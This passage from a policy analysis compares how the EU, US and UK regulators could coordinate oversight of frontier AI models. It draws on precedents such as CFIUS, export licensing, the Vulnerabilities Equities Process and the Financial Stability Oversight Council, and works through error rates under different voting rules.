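If the American developer had also made the hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the Irish authority would supervise the employer using the tool. The authority could send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office would have up to four months to announce whether it would act, and would have to explain a refusal. Applicants could keep losing jobs while the authority waited for an answer.

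France plans to divide the work similarly. A plan its government published in September 2025 made the consumer protection directorate the coordinator and split supervision among bodies including the data protection authority, the banking supervisor and the broadcasting regulator. In both countries, bank supervisors already understand credit and medicines regulators already understand devices, which is an advantage. But each body also needs people who understand AI, or a reliable way to borrow them.

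### Clear rules, slow machinery

A published procedure would have addressed several complaints about the American actions in June. Two developers with similar models would face the same duties, and each could find out in advance what evidence the regulator wanted. The Commission would have to follow the same steps even if one company had quarrelled with a government department. A written rule cannot prevent bias in choosing whom to investigate, but a court can check the decision against it.

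Slowness is a more serious weakness. Lutnick stopped two models within hours, whereas the Commission spent its first months of enforcement gathering information. The Commission could probably move faster in an emergency, since the Act does not always require a full evaluation before a recall. But officials who have never tested a model would find it hard to justify a recall in court.

The Commission is trying to build that ability. In September it was working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. These steps are sensible, but they suggest that the EU gained legal power over frontier models before it had the technical means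 to use it fully.

It is also somewhat unclear how early the power applies. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer might rely on this exclusion if an unreleased model caused harm during internal use, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July.

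The European Commission associates systemic risk mainly with the most advanced models at any given time, but the compute threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office will therefore have to spend more and more of its time on models well behind the frontier.

The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, without passing a new law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend this to six. That is a long wait when models' cyber skills improve as fast as UK AISI has measured. In an urgent case, designation under Annex XIII is better, because the Commission can apply it to one model without changing the threshold for all models. The Commission would still need evidence about what that model can do.

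## Settling disputes between agencies

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can act against a model without any other institution's consent. US departments share power more evenly, and some of their disputes over security and trade are much older than AI. The government relies on escalation to settle these disputes, passing unresolved ones to more senior officials under a deadline.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Export licensing controls the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret, usually for spying. In all three, some of the agencies involved normally want to say yes and others want to say no.

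### Foreign investment

CFIUS has nine regular voting members. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lists seven: the Attorney General and the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. An executive order, the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States*, adds the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee and names a lead agency for each deal. Other members may make their own inquiries, but they must contact the companies through the lead agency or in its presence, so a buyer does not have to negotiate with nine agencies separately.

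The committee has 45 days to review a deal after accepting the companies' notice. It can then open an investigation, which lasts up to 45 more days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the President, he has 15 days to announce a decision. The whole process can therefore take up to 120 days.

A single member can force an investigation by telling the chair that a deal threatens national security and that the threat remains, but cannot block the deal alone. The committee works by consensus, and the law doesn't specify how many votes a decision needs. When members cannot agree, those who favour a different recommendation must justify it in writing, with their own risk analysis where appropriate. If the committee still cannot decide whether to recommend a ban, it must send the case to the President.

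The Director of National Intelligence sits on the committee without a vote and has 30 days to analyse the threat from each deal. The analysis must include the views of the intelligence agencies concerned and any gaps in what they know. By law the Director has no policy role on the committee, and the other members must protect the independence of the analysis. If a deal would also disrupt the intelligence agencies' own operations, the Director can describe that in a separate assessment, so that members can distinguish it from the threat posed by the buyer.

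CFIUS divides its analysis into three parts. Threat is the foreign buyer's intent and capability to harm national security, vulnerability is the weakness that the American business presents, and consequences are the harm that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that weakness. Suppose a buyer with links to a hostile state wants a company whose software runs hospital equipment. The Treasury might doubt that the buyer means any harm, while Homeland Security worries about how many hospitals use the software. Rating each part separately, instead of giving one overall rating, lets the agencies see that they disagree only about the threat and ask the Director for better evidence on it.

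The committee can attach conditions to a deal only if it finds that they resolve the danger and that officials can check compliance. The President can prohibit a deal only if he finds credible evidence of a threat and judges other laws inadequate, and courts cannot review those findings.

CFIUS reached the last step, a decision by the President, when Japan's Nippon Steel tried to buy U.S. Steel. The committee told President Biden in December 2024 that its members could not agree, and he prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal that June, with conditions. The procedure had sent the dispute to someone who could settle it, but the decision changed under a new President.

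### Export licences

President Clinton set the procedure for export licences in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995). The Commerce Department leads the process, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, as could the now-defunct Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. An agency can also tell Commerce which kinds of application it does not want to review.

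Commerce has nine days to check an application and refer it to the other agencies, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. Under the order, an agency that sends nothing within 30 days, or objects without giving reasons, counts as having no objection.

When the agencies disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair is appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The chair hears the other members and then decides alone, within 14 days. An agency that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of officials at assistant secretary level. It then has five days to appeal that committee's decision to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of department heads. Both bodies decide by majority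 vote within 11 days. An agency that disagrees with the board has five days to appeal to the President. The application must be resolved or referred to the President within 90 days.

A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the agency must sign the next two. A mid-level official with a weak objection will have trouble persuading a cabinet secretary to put it in a letter to the President.

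The board must consider the domestic economy as well as foreign policy, national security and the spread of weapons. CFIUS can act only on national security. The board is therefore the better precedent for a dispute in which one ministry fears an attack and another fears lost sales.

The procedure applies to licence applications but not to Commerce's decision to require a licence, so the Fable 5 directive did not go through it.

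### Software flaws

The VEP's subject is the closest of the three to AI, since a flaw that helps an intelligence agency break into a foreign network also leaves American hospitals and banks open to attack. In May 2017, hackers used a stolen NSA tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The tool exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years.

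In November 2017 the White House released a charter for the process, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it, so the burden of proof falls on the agency that wants to keep the flaw secret.

The Equities Review Board has ten members: the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA, which finds many of the flaws, serves as its secretariat.

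An agency that discovers a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or disagree, and those that disagree have another seven to look for a compromise with the agency that found the flaw. If they fail, the board takes up the case at its monthly meeting, or sooner if the matter is urgent. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency with an interest in the flaw can contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the committees of the National Security Council. Otherwise, the decision is final. The board reviews every flaw it has decided to keep each year.

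| | CFIUS | Export licensing | VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Nine officials, plus others for particular deals | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy | Ten departments and agencies |
| Lead | Treasury chairs; a lead agency for each deal | Commerce | White House director; NSA as secretariat |
| Deadlines | 45 days, then 45 to 60; President has 15 | 90 days to a decision or referral | 13 business days before the board; no fixed limit afterwards |
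| Decision rule | Consensus | Chair decides alone, then majority votes on appeal | Consensus, then a vote |
| Effect of silence | No general rule | Counts as no objection | An uncontested decision becomes final |
| Last resort | President | President | National Security Council process, headed by the President |
| Main legal basis | Statute and executive order | Statute, executive order and regulation | Executive policy |

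### Which rules still apply

The CFIUS law is in force. Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* dates the law's latest amendment to January 2021. CFIUS's *laws and guidance* still includes the executive order, along with an investment policy that President Trump issued in February 2025.

Executive Order 12981 also remains in force, with amendments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, current to March 2026, repeats the order's deadlines, silence rule and appeals. An export rule that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still sends disputes through the same procedure. When Congress rewrote the export-control law in 2018, it added its opinion that licensing should be consistent with the order, according to Counsel Stack's *Administration of export controls*. That opinion does not bind a President.

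The regulation still lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress merged into the State Department in 1999. The merger seems to have reduced the number of voting agencies from five to four, so votes can now tie. Neither the order nor the regulation provides a tie-breaker.

The VEP's current status is harder to confirm. Its charter is a policy document, so a President could change it without telling the public. In 2018, the White House abolished the post of the official who directed the process, though the charter allows for an equivalent successor. The government has not announced a replacement for the charter, and the process was still running in 2023, the latest year for which the government has released a figure.

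### Deadlines on paper and in practice

CFIUS publishes the most about how quickly it works. According to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, the committee handled 347 filings in 2025, made up of 207 full notices and 140 short declarations. It cleared 67 per cent of transactions in the first stage, which lasts 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice.

That percentage leaves out the days when the deadlines were paused. The law pauses them whenever Congress fails to fund the government. According to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, three such lapses paused them for more than 120 days in all. The committee opened investigations into 114 of the 207 notices (55 per cent) and used the 15-day extension eight times. The share investigated was close to the ten-year figure of 56 per cent, or 1,261 of 2,263 notices, given in a second Mondaq article on the same report.

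Companies can also restart the 90-day limit by withdrawing a notice and filing it again. In 2025 they withdrew 61 notices, all but three after an investigation had begun, and refiled 51, about a quarter of the year's notices. A company may prefer this to a rushed refusal, and some use the time to negotiate conditions, but the practice makes the limit less firm than it looks. National Law Review notes that committee officials want fewer such cases.

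Very few disputes end in a ban, and most of the committee's power lies in bargaining before a formal decision. The President prohibited two of the transactions notified in 2025, and companies abandoned seven others after the committee found no adequate conditions or the companies rejected the ones it proposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* counted 11 deals that Presidents had prohibited in the committee's history.

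Staffing has been a weakness. The Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that the committee's caseload grew by 55 per cent between 2011 and 2016, while its staff grew by 11 per cent.

There is less public evidence on export licences. The regulation says the Operating Committee's chair decides within 14 days, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* says this takes 14 days or less "on average", so some decisions must take longer. Reuters, citing the bureau's latest annual figures, reported that applications took 38 days on average in the 2023 financial year. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because the bureau had nearly stopped working.

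That backlog shows a gap in the silence rule. The Defense Department loses its say in a decision if it does not respond within 30 days, but the exporter does not automatically get a licence if Commerce does not respond within 90. The deadlines therefore put much more pressure on the agencies that Commerce consults than on Commerce itself. Time spent on requests for more information, checks on the buyer and talks with other governments also does not count toward the deadlines.

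The VEP publishes the least. New America's Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for open and secure technology, welcomed the charter's release but called the process "highly secretive" in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. The office did not say how many flaws the government kept secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it disclosed nearly all the flaws that agencies submitted that year or only a small part, or whether the board follows its own preference for disclosure.

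### Veto, majority and unanimity

How often a joint body makes mistakes depends on how many agencies must object before it blocks an AI model. Suppose five agencies judge each new model. Each agency wrongly objects to a safe model 5 per cent of the time and misses a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

If any one agency can veto a release, a safe model is released only if all five clear it. Each agency clears a safe model 95 per cent of the time, so all five do so 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), and the group holds back the other 23 per cent. A dangerous model is released only if all five miss the danger. Each agency misses it 20 per cent of the time, so the chance of release is about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵).

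If a hold requires all five agencies to object, fewer safe models are held but more dangerous ones are released. The chance that all five spot a dangerous model is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent, so the other 67 per cent of dangerous models go on sale.

Under majority rule, three of the five agencies must object to block a model, so the group releases a dangerous model whenever three or more agencies miss the danger. Exactly three can miss it in ten ways, four in five ways and all five in one way. If each agency has a 20 per cent chance of missing it, these cases have probabilities of 5.1, 0.6 and 0.03 per cent, for a total of about 5.8 per cent. If each agency has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, the same calculation gives about a 0.1 per cent chance that the group blocks it.

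| Objections needed to hold a model | Safe models held | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One (veto) | 23% | 0.03% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Three (majority) | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Four | 0.003% | 26% |
| Five (unanimity) | Under 0.001% | 67% |

People often say that agencies should act "unanimously" without specifying what happens if they disagree. A rule that all five must approve a release gives each agency a veto over it and belongs in the top row, while a rule that all five must approve a hold belongs in the bottom row.

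A rule that holds a model after two objections may be better than majority voting, which needs three. If 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, moving from three objections to two would hold about 19 more safe models and stop about five more dangerous ones, or about four needless holds for each additional dangerous model stopped. Moving from two objections to a veto would hold another 183 safe models and stop less than one more dangerous model, a ratio of nearly 290 to one. A government that thought a dangerous release 50 times as harmful as a needless hold should therefore choose two objections. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, both ratios would be 11 times as high, and the same government would only slightly prefer two objections to a majority.

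CFIUS sets a low threshold for examining a deal more closely and a high one for stopping it, and the calculated error rates support that design. Suppose one objection triggered a second examination of an AI model, and two objections after that examination could hold the model. If the agencies judged afresh on new evidence, they would hold only 0.5 per cent of safe models and release only 0.7 per cent of dangerous ones. However, 23 per cent of safe models would have to wait for the second examination.

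Agencies may also behave differently once they know the rule. An agency with a veto can threaten to use it unless it gets something unrelated. To prevent this, the CFIUS order forbids departments from tying their other decisions to how they use their powers on the committee. Under majority voting, a small agency may put in little work because it expects the others to catch any danger.

Requiring unanimity can also change how officials vote, an effect the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out for juries in the 1990s. If a hold needs all five votes, an official's vote affects the outcome only when the other four object. She may conclude that they know something she doesn't, and object despite her own evidence. Some safe models would then be more likely to be held than the table shows.

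### When everyone reads the same test

The table's low error rates assume that agencies make errors independently, which they don't when they share an evaluator. Suppose all five agencies follow the same CAISI report. If it misses a dangerous ability, they all miss it. Their five votes then carry no more information than one, so under every voting rule they hold back 5 per cent of safe models and release 20 per cent of dangerous ones.

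Real agencies would fall in between. Suppose they follow the shared report in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, with the same error rates as before.

| Objections needed | Safe models held | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One (veto) | 14% | 10% |
| Two | 3.6% | 10% |
| Three (majority) | 2.6% | 13% |
| Five (unanimity) | 2.5% | 44% |

The shared report weakens the veto most. The veto now lets through a tenth of dangerous models, about 300 times as many as before, and still holds back one safe model in seven. Requiring two objections lets through almost as few dangerous models and holds back far fewer safe ones. No voting rule in this example can reduce dangerous releases below 10 per cent, because the shared report misleads every agency at once that often.

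A second evaluator with its own tests would help more than having every agency test every model, which would be wasteful. Evidence from outside the tests, such as intelligence on attackers, would also help more, because its errors are less likely to coincide with the evaluator's. CFIUS gets some of this benefit by having the Director of National Intelligence analyse the threat while other members study the business and the possible harm.

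Shared data still helps when two ministries want different thresholds. If both start from the same test result, neither can win by commissioning another test that favors its position, and they can argue about values instead.

### What carries over to AI models

CFIUS's separation of analysis from voting would work well for AI too. An evaluator could report on a model's abilities without voting on its release, just as the Director of National Intelligence reports to CFIUS but has no vote or policy role there. The United States has mostly combined these roles for AI. The NSA director both helps build the tests and judges the results, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

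The analysis by threat, vulnerability and consequence needs more adaptation. CFIUS studies one buyer, and officials can investigate its owners and history. A public model may have millions of users, so the threat is everyone who might misuse it, including people unknown to any security service. Vulnerability would have to cover both the model's safeguards and the defences of likely targets.

Requiring agencies to give reasons would add little work. An agency that wants to hold a model could cite a test result and a legal power, just as an agency that opposes an export licence must cite a statute and a regulation. Written dissents are useful even when the dissenter loses, because officials can compare them with what the model later does.

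Counting silence as consent prevents an overworked or reluctant agency from stalling a release, but it is riskier because the agency with the fewest AI specialists is the most likely to miss the deadline. None of the three procedures gives the health department a regular vote, although it would have an obvious interest in a model with advanced biological skills. An AI procedure could start an agency's response period only after the agency receives the test results, and let it ask once for missing information. The export order gives agencies ten days to make such a request.

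The export procedure is too slow for AI releases. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within 11 days of its launch, and the voluntary US review lasts up to 30 days. If every step of the export procedure were cut to a third to fit within 30 days, agencies would have ten days to make a recommendation and less than two to file each appeal. Officials can write an objection in two days, but an evaluator may need longer to run a new test. Removing one of the committees would save more time than speeding up all of them. The number of cases is less of a problem, since CAISI has evaluated dozens of models, while CFIUS handles hundreds of filings a year.

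Under the VEP, agencies do a yearly review of flaws they have kept secret. That would also be too slow for a withheld AI model, because public models could catch up long before the review.

The greatest difference is what happens while the agencies argue. An exporter cannot ship controlled goods without a licence, and the government keeps a software flaw secret until the board decides to disclose it. CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during its review, and it can also review completed deals. Mondaq mentions a July 2025 order that undid a purchase from 2020. In each case, the cautious side can tolerate delay, and the deadlines mainly protect those who want to go ahead.

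With AI models, by contrast, delay favours release. A US developer needs no licence to release a model, so it can go ahead once the voluntary review ends, whether or not the agencies have agreed. An agency that wants the release can therefore get its way by prolonging the dispute. In a government shutdown, the CFIUS deadlines would be paused and the foreign buyer would have to wait, but the developer could still release its model.

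A veto in the voluntary system is only a request, but the percentages for held models are based on the assumption that the group can hold models. Congress could change this by letting officials impose a short hold during an appeal. If officials missed the deadline, the model could go on sale. Without a hold, an appeal to the President helps only if he decides before the launch date.

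## Coordinating regulators that already have powers

Appeals and votes can settle whether one model goes on sale, but they are little help with the many products that companies then build on it. Those products come before the regulators of banks, hospitals, broadcasters and employers at different times and under different laws. These regulators already have staff and legal powers, so a government can start with them instead of waiting for a new law. But it is difficult to get them to treat similar products alike and to notice dangers that none of them covers.

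### Five principles and many regulators

Britain has followed this course since March 2023, when a government white paper set out five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a decision and have it put right. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields but gave the principles no legal force. The medicines regulator therefore works out what safety means for software that reads scans, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) what fairness means for a loan.

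Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a February answer in which Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, defended this approach. Because AI has so many applications, he wanted regulators to deal with the vast majority of systems at the point of use. Each regulator can then look for the problems it understands. For example, Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia across the AI industry.

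The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had the central role, watching for risks across sectors and pressing regulators to explain how they would handle AI. In January 2026 the science secretary asked 19 regulators to each publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament, though she could not tell an independent regulator how to decide a case.

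Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the science ministry when he took office in July. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says that the ministry's AI strategy work and UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Online safety went to the culture department. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Narayan now attends cabinet meetings and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the break-up "a big mistake", and UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave after random reorganisations. Downing Street argued that the change would make technology part of its economic policy.

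The Cabinet Office should be able to bring departments together more easily than the science ministry did. But Ofcom, the communications regulator, must now deal with one department on online safety and another on AI strategy, and a single chatbot can involve both subjects.

### A forum without authority over its members

Some regulators had begun to coordinate before the white paper. In July 2020 the CMA, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The FCA joined the following year. The forum has a chief executive and a small core team, and draws on its members' staff for its projects. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* lists joint teams on algorithms, the design of online services, advertising technology and end-to-end encryption.

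In April 2024 the forum opened a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, as a one-year pilot with about £2 million of government money. Companies could use the hub if their new product fell under at least two of the four regulators. A firm planning a chatbot for pension savers, for instance, might need to ask the FCA whether the chatbot's answers counted as financial advice and the ICO how long it could keep the conversations. It could send both questions to the hub together and get a single reply.

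The advice was free, informal and not binding on the regulators. The forum published anonymised answers for other companies to use. The answers show that regulators with different statutes can agree on shared wording, but they are weak evidence that the service worked. A proper evaluation would need to establish what the companies did next, and whether asking each regulator separately would have produced conflicting answers.

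The forum has no power over its members. If the ICO wants a company to collect less data about its users and Ofcom wants the company to check their ages, the forum can arrange talks and publish a joint statement, but each regulator still has to follow its own Act. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that the government put the forum on a statutory footing and let it direct its members, but ministers did not do so.

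The forum's membership is also narrow. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and those outside the forum include the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law. Cooperation also cannot give regulators a power that none of them has. Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC, for example, cannot approve or refuse a new AI product before launch.

### Two committees ask for a regulator

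On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses, called for one AI bill and a single statutory oversight body. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the regulator needed "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

The committee's main complaint was that existing law applies mostly to organisations that use AI and hardly at all to the developers who build it. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* explains that the Human Rights Act binds public authorities, while private companies do nearly all AI development. It adds that the Equality Act covers people who provide services to the public but not sales from one business to another, so it may not apply to the developer of a biased model. Witnesses also said that people who think AI has wronged them don't know which regulator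 to approach.

In the case of the hiring tool that seemed to rank women too low, a rejected applicant in Britain could complain to the ICO about how her data was used or bring a discrimination claim against the employer, perhaps with the EHRC's help. Neither route would give anyone the right to test the model inside the tool.

Under the committee's plan, the new body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order dangerous systems off the market and arrange affordable remedies for individuals. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that developers of powerful models would also have to submit them to UK AISI, which would get its own statute. The plan would create two public testers, so someone would have to divide the work between them. The ICO had told the committee that the privacy problems, though complex, were not "insurmountable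 under the current legislation".

The House of Commons committee on business and science made a narrower proposal in November. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps that the committee found, including no risk thresholds, no legal right of access to models and no duty to report near misses. The committee wants a regulator separate from UK AISI, with powers to pause dangerous training and to delay or prohibit a release. UK AISI would supply the evidence, the regulator would enforce the requirements, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. For frontier models this is the better design because, like CFIUS, it separates analysis from decisions.

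### What the government has agreed to

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the most powerful AI models, but no bill followed. In October 2025, a witness told the UK Parliament's human rights committee that ministers had reportedly delayed the consultation and that they meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

In July 2026, shortly before Burnham took over, a minister who was asked in the Lords about AI legislation pointed to a bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

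Burnham's ministers have sounded more willing to legislate, though not consistently. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in September the government declined to back a bill by Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence, but was exploring narrower measures on national security. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the minister Narayan as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated the law, since a developer who copies material without permission risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train a model. Days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

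The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* complains that the date passed without any commitments. On 30 November Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. The announcement included neither an AI bill nor a regulator. A cabinet committee can settle disputes between ministers, but it cannot order the ICO to drop an investigation or give Ofcom a power that Parliament has withheld.

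### One maize plant and three agencies

The United States faced a similar choice over genetic engineering and also decided against a new regulator. In 1986 the White House science office issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, on the premise that existing laws were mostly adequate. It divided products among agencies by their use, with the Department of Agriculture dealing with risks to crops and other plants, the EPA with pesticides, and the FDA with food.

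A single plant can fall under the Department of Agriculture, the EPA and the FDA. StarLink maize contained a bacterial gene that made it produce a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars. The Department of Agriculture examined whether the plant could become a pest, and lifted its controls on it in 1998. The EPA treated the protein as a pesticide. That year it approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, because the protein broke down slowly in simulated digestion, a possible sign of an allergen. The FDA enforces the EPA's limits on pesticide residues, so it was responsible for keeping the maize out of human food.

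In September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, and Aventis, which owned StarLink, gave up the product's registration. Government scientists later tested blood from people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused an allergy.

Each agency had formally done its job, but the EPA's condition depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping two kinds of maize apart, and no agency checked closely enough that they did. The EPA later stopped approving such crops for feed alone. A restriction on how customers may use an AI model would have the same weakness unless someone monitored how they used it after approval.

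Dividing work by use can also leave a product with no regulator. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided that it had no authority over a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because its authority was based on plant pests and the developer had used no genetic material from one. The grass made no pesticide and was not intended as food, so the other two agencies had little to examine. The department rewrote its rules in 2020, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024 and restored the old rules.

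### A council that can designate a company

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has more authority than either of these arrangements. Congress created it in 2010, after a financial crisis in which no regulator had been responsible for the system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and the other nine voting members are the heads of eight financial regulators and an independent insurance expert.

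The Council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the serving members, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. When all ten seats are filled, at least six other members must join the Secretary, who can therefore block a designation but cannot make one alone.

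Under guidance from 2012, the Council worked in three stages. It first selected companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied them using information that regulators and the public already had. In the last stage, it asked a company for more information, voted on a proposed designation, offered a hearing and voted again. The company could then go to court.

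The insurer MetLife did so after the Council designated it in December 2014 by nine votes to one, with the insurance expert dissenting. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. She held that the Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. Under that guidance, the Council was supposed to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it had assumed MetLife's distress and studied only the effects. She also held that the Council should have considered the cost of designation to MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration. That October the Council released Prudential, the last company still designated.

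The Council rewrote its guidance twice. In 2019 it decided to look at risky activities across the market before turning to single companies, to estimate how likely a company was to fail, and to designate a company only if the benefits exceeded the costs. In 2023, under another administration, it removed all three requirements. In the earlier example of two ministries and one model, this is like first requiring the ministries to estimate the probability of a loss and the drawbacks of holding back, then letting them decide mainly on the size of the loss. The threshold changed even though the voting rule stayed fixed in statute.

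The Council's power over its own members is much weaker. It can recommend that a regulator apply stricter standards to an activity, and the regulator must then do so or explain in writing within 90 days why not. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission could not agree on reforms to money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts. The Council published proposed recommendations that November, and the Commission adopted its own reforms in 2014. The Council never issued a final recommendation, but the pressure probably helped. The British forum has no comparable way to require a member to respond to a recommendation.

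### How well agencies collaborate

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has studied many such groups, and in 2023 it published eight leading practices for collaboration. They make a useful checklist for Britain.

| GAO's practice | British AI regulators in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Five shared principles, which each regulator interprets |
| Ensure accountability | Regulators answer for their own statutes, not for the joint result |
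| Bridge organisational cultures | Joint teams among the forum's four members |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Central role moved to the Cabinet Office in July |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | People with complaints find the overlaps confusing |
| Include relevant participants | Four in the forum, of at least 13 with an interest |
| Leverage resources and information | EHRC budget frozen since 2012 |
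| Develop and update written agreements | Joint statements; ministers asked 19 regulators for plans |

GAO usually assesses one programme at a time against these practices, often one that already worries Congress, so its findings do not show how often agencies follow the practices overall. They do show a pattern of agencies cooperating on individual cases but neglecting what happens between those cases. In 2008 GAO found that the three biotechnology agencies routinely coordinated on particular crops but had no joint programme for monitoring those crops once farmers were growing them. In 2023 it found that seven financial regulators lacked a formal way to respond together to the risks of crypto assets, although all seven already sat on the Oversight Council.

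### One regulator or several

Supporters of a specialist AI regulator and supporters of a coordinating body both appeal to expertise. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the human rights committee, compared AI to the pharmaceutical industry, where no developed country would do without a specialist regulator. The regulators who gave evidence preferred a coordinating body, because someone who understands hospitals or broadcasting is better placed to judge AI there, though they also had their own authority to protect. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026), which comes from a law firm rather than a regulator, makes a similar case, warning that a central body could lack specialist knowledge and apply one approach to every industry. The pharmaceutical comparison fits frontier models better than their uses, because testing a model for hacking skills is a specialism of its own,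 whereas judging a loan decision takes knowledge of lending.

A single regulator could give "fairness" one meaning, but companies might still have more than one supervisor. A bank, for example, would presumably still answer to the FCA and the ICO. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, offers a compromise in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), which calls for a law based on principles that would apply across all sectors. His 2023 bill would have created an AI authority to align existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

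The usual argument that an industry can capture one regulator more easily than several holds only if companies cannot choose among them. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal supervisor, which Congress later abolished, by changing its legal form. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted British regulators to have better powers to share information, partly so that technology companies could not play one off against another. Existing regulators are also subject to political pressure. In January 2025 ministers, who were pressing regulators to support growth, replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business.

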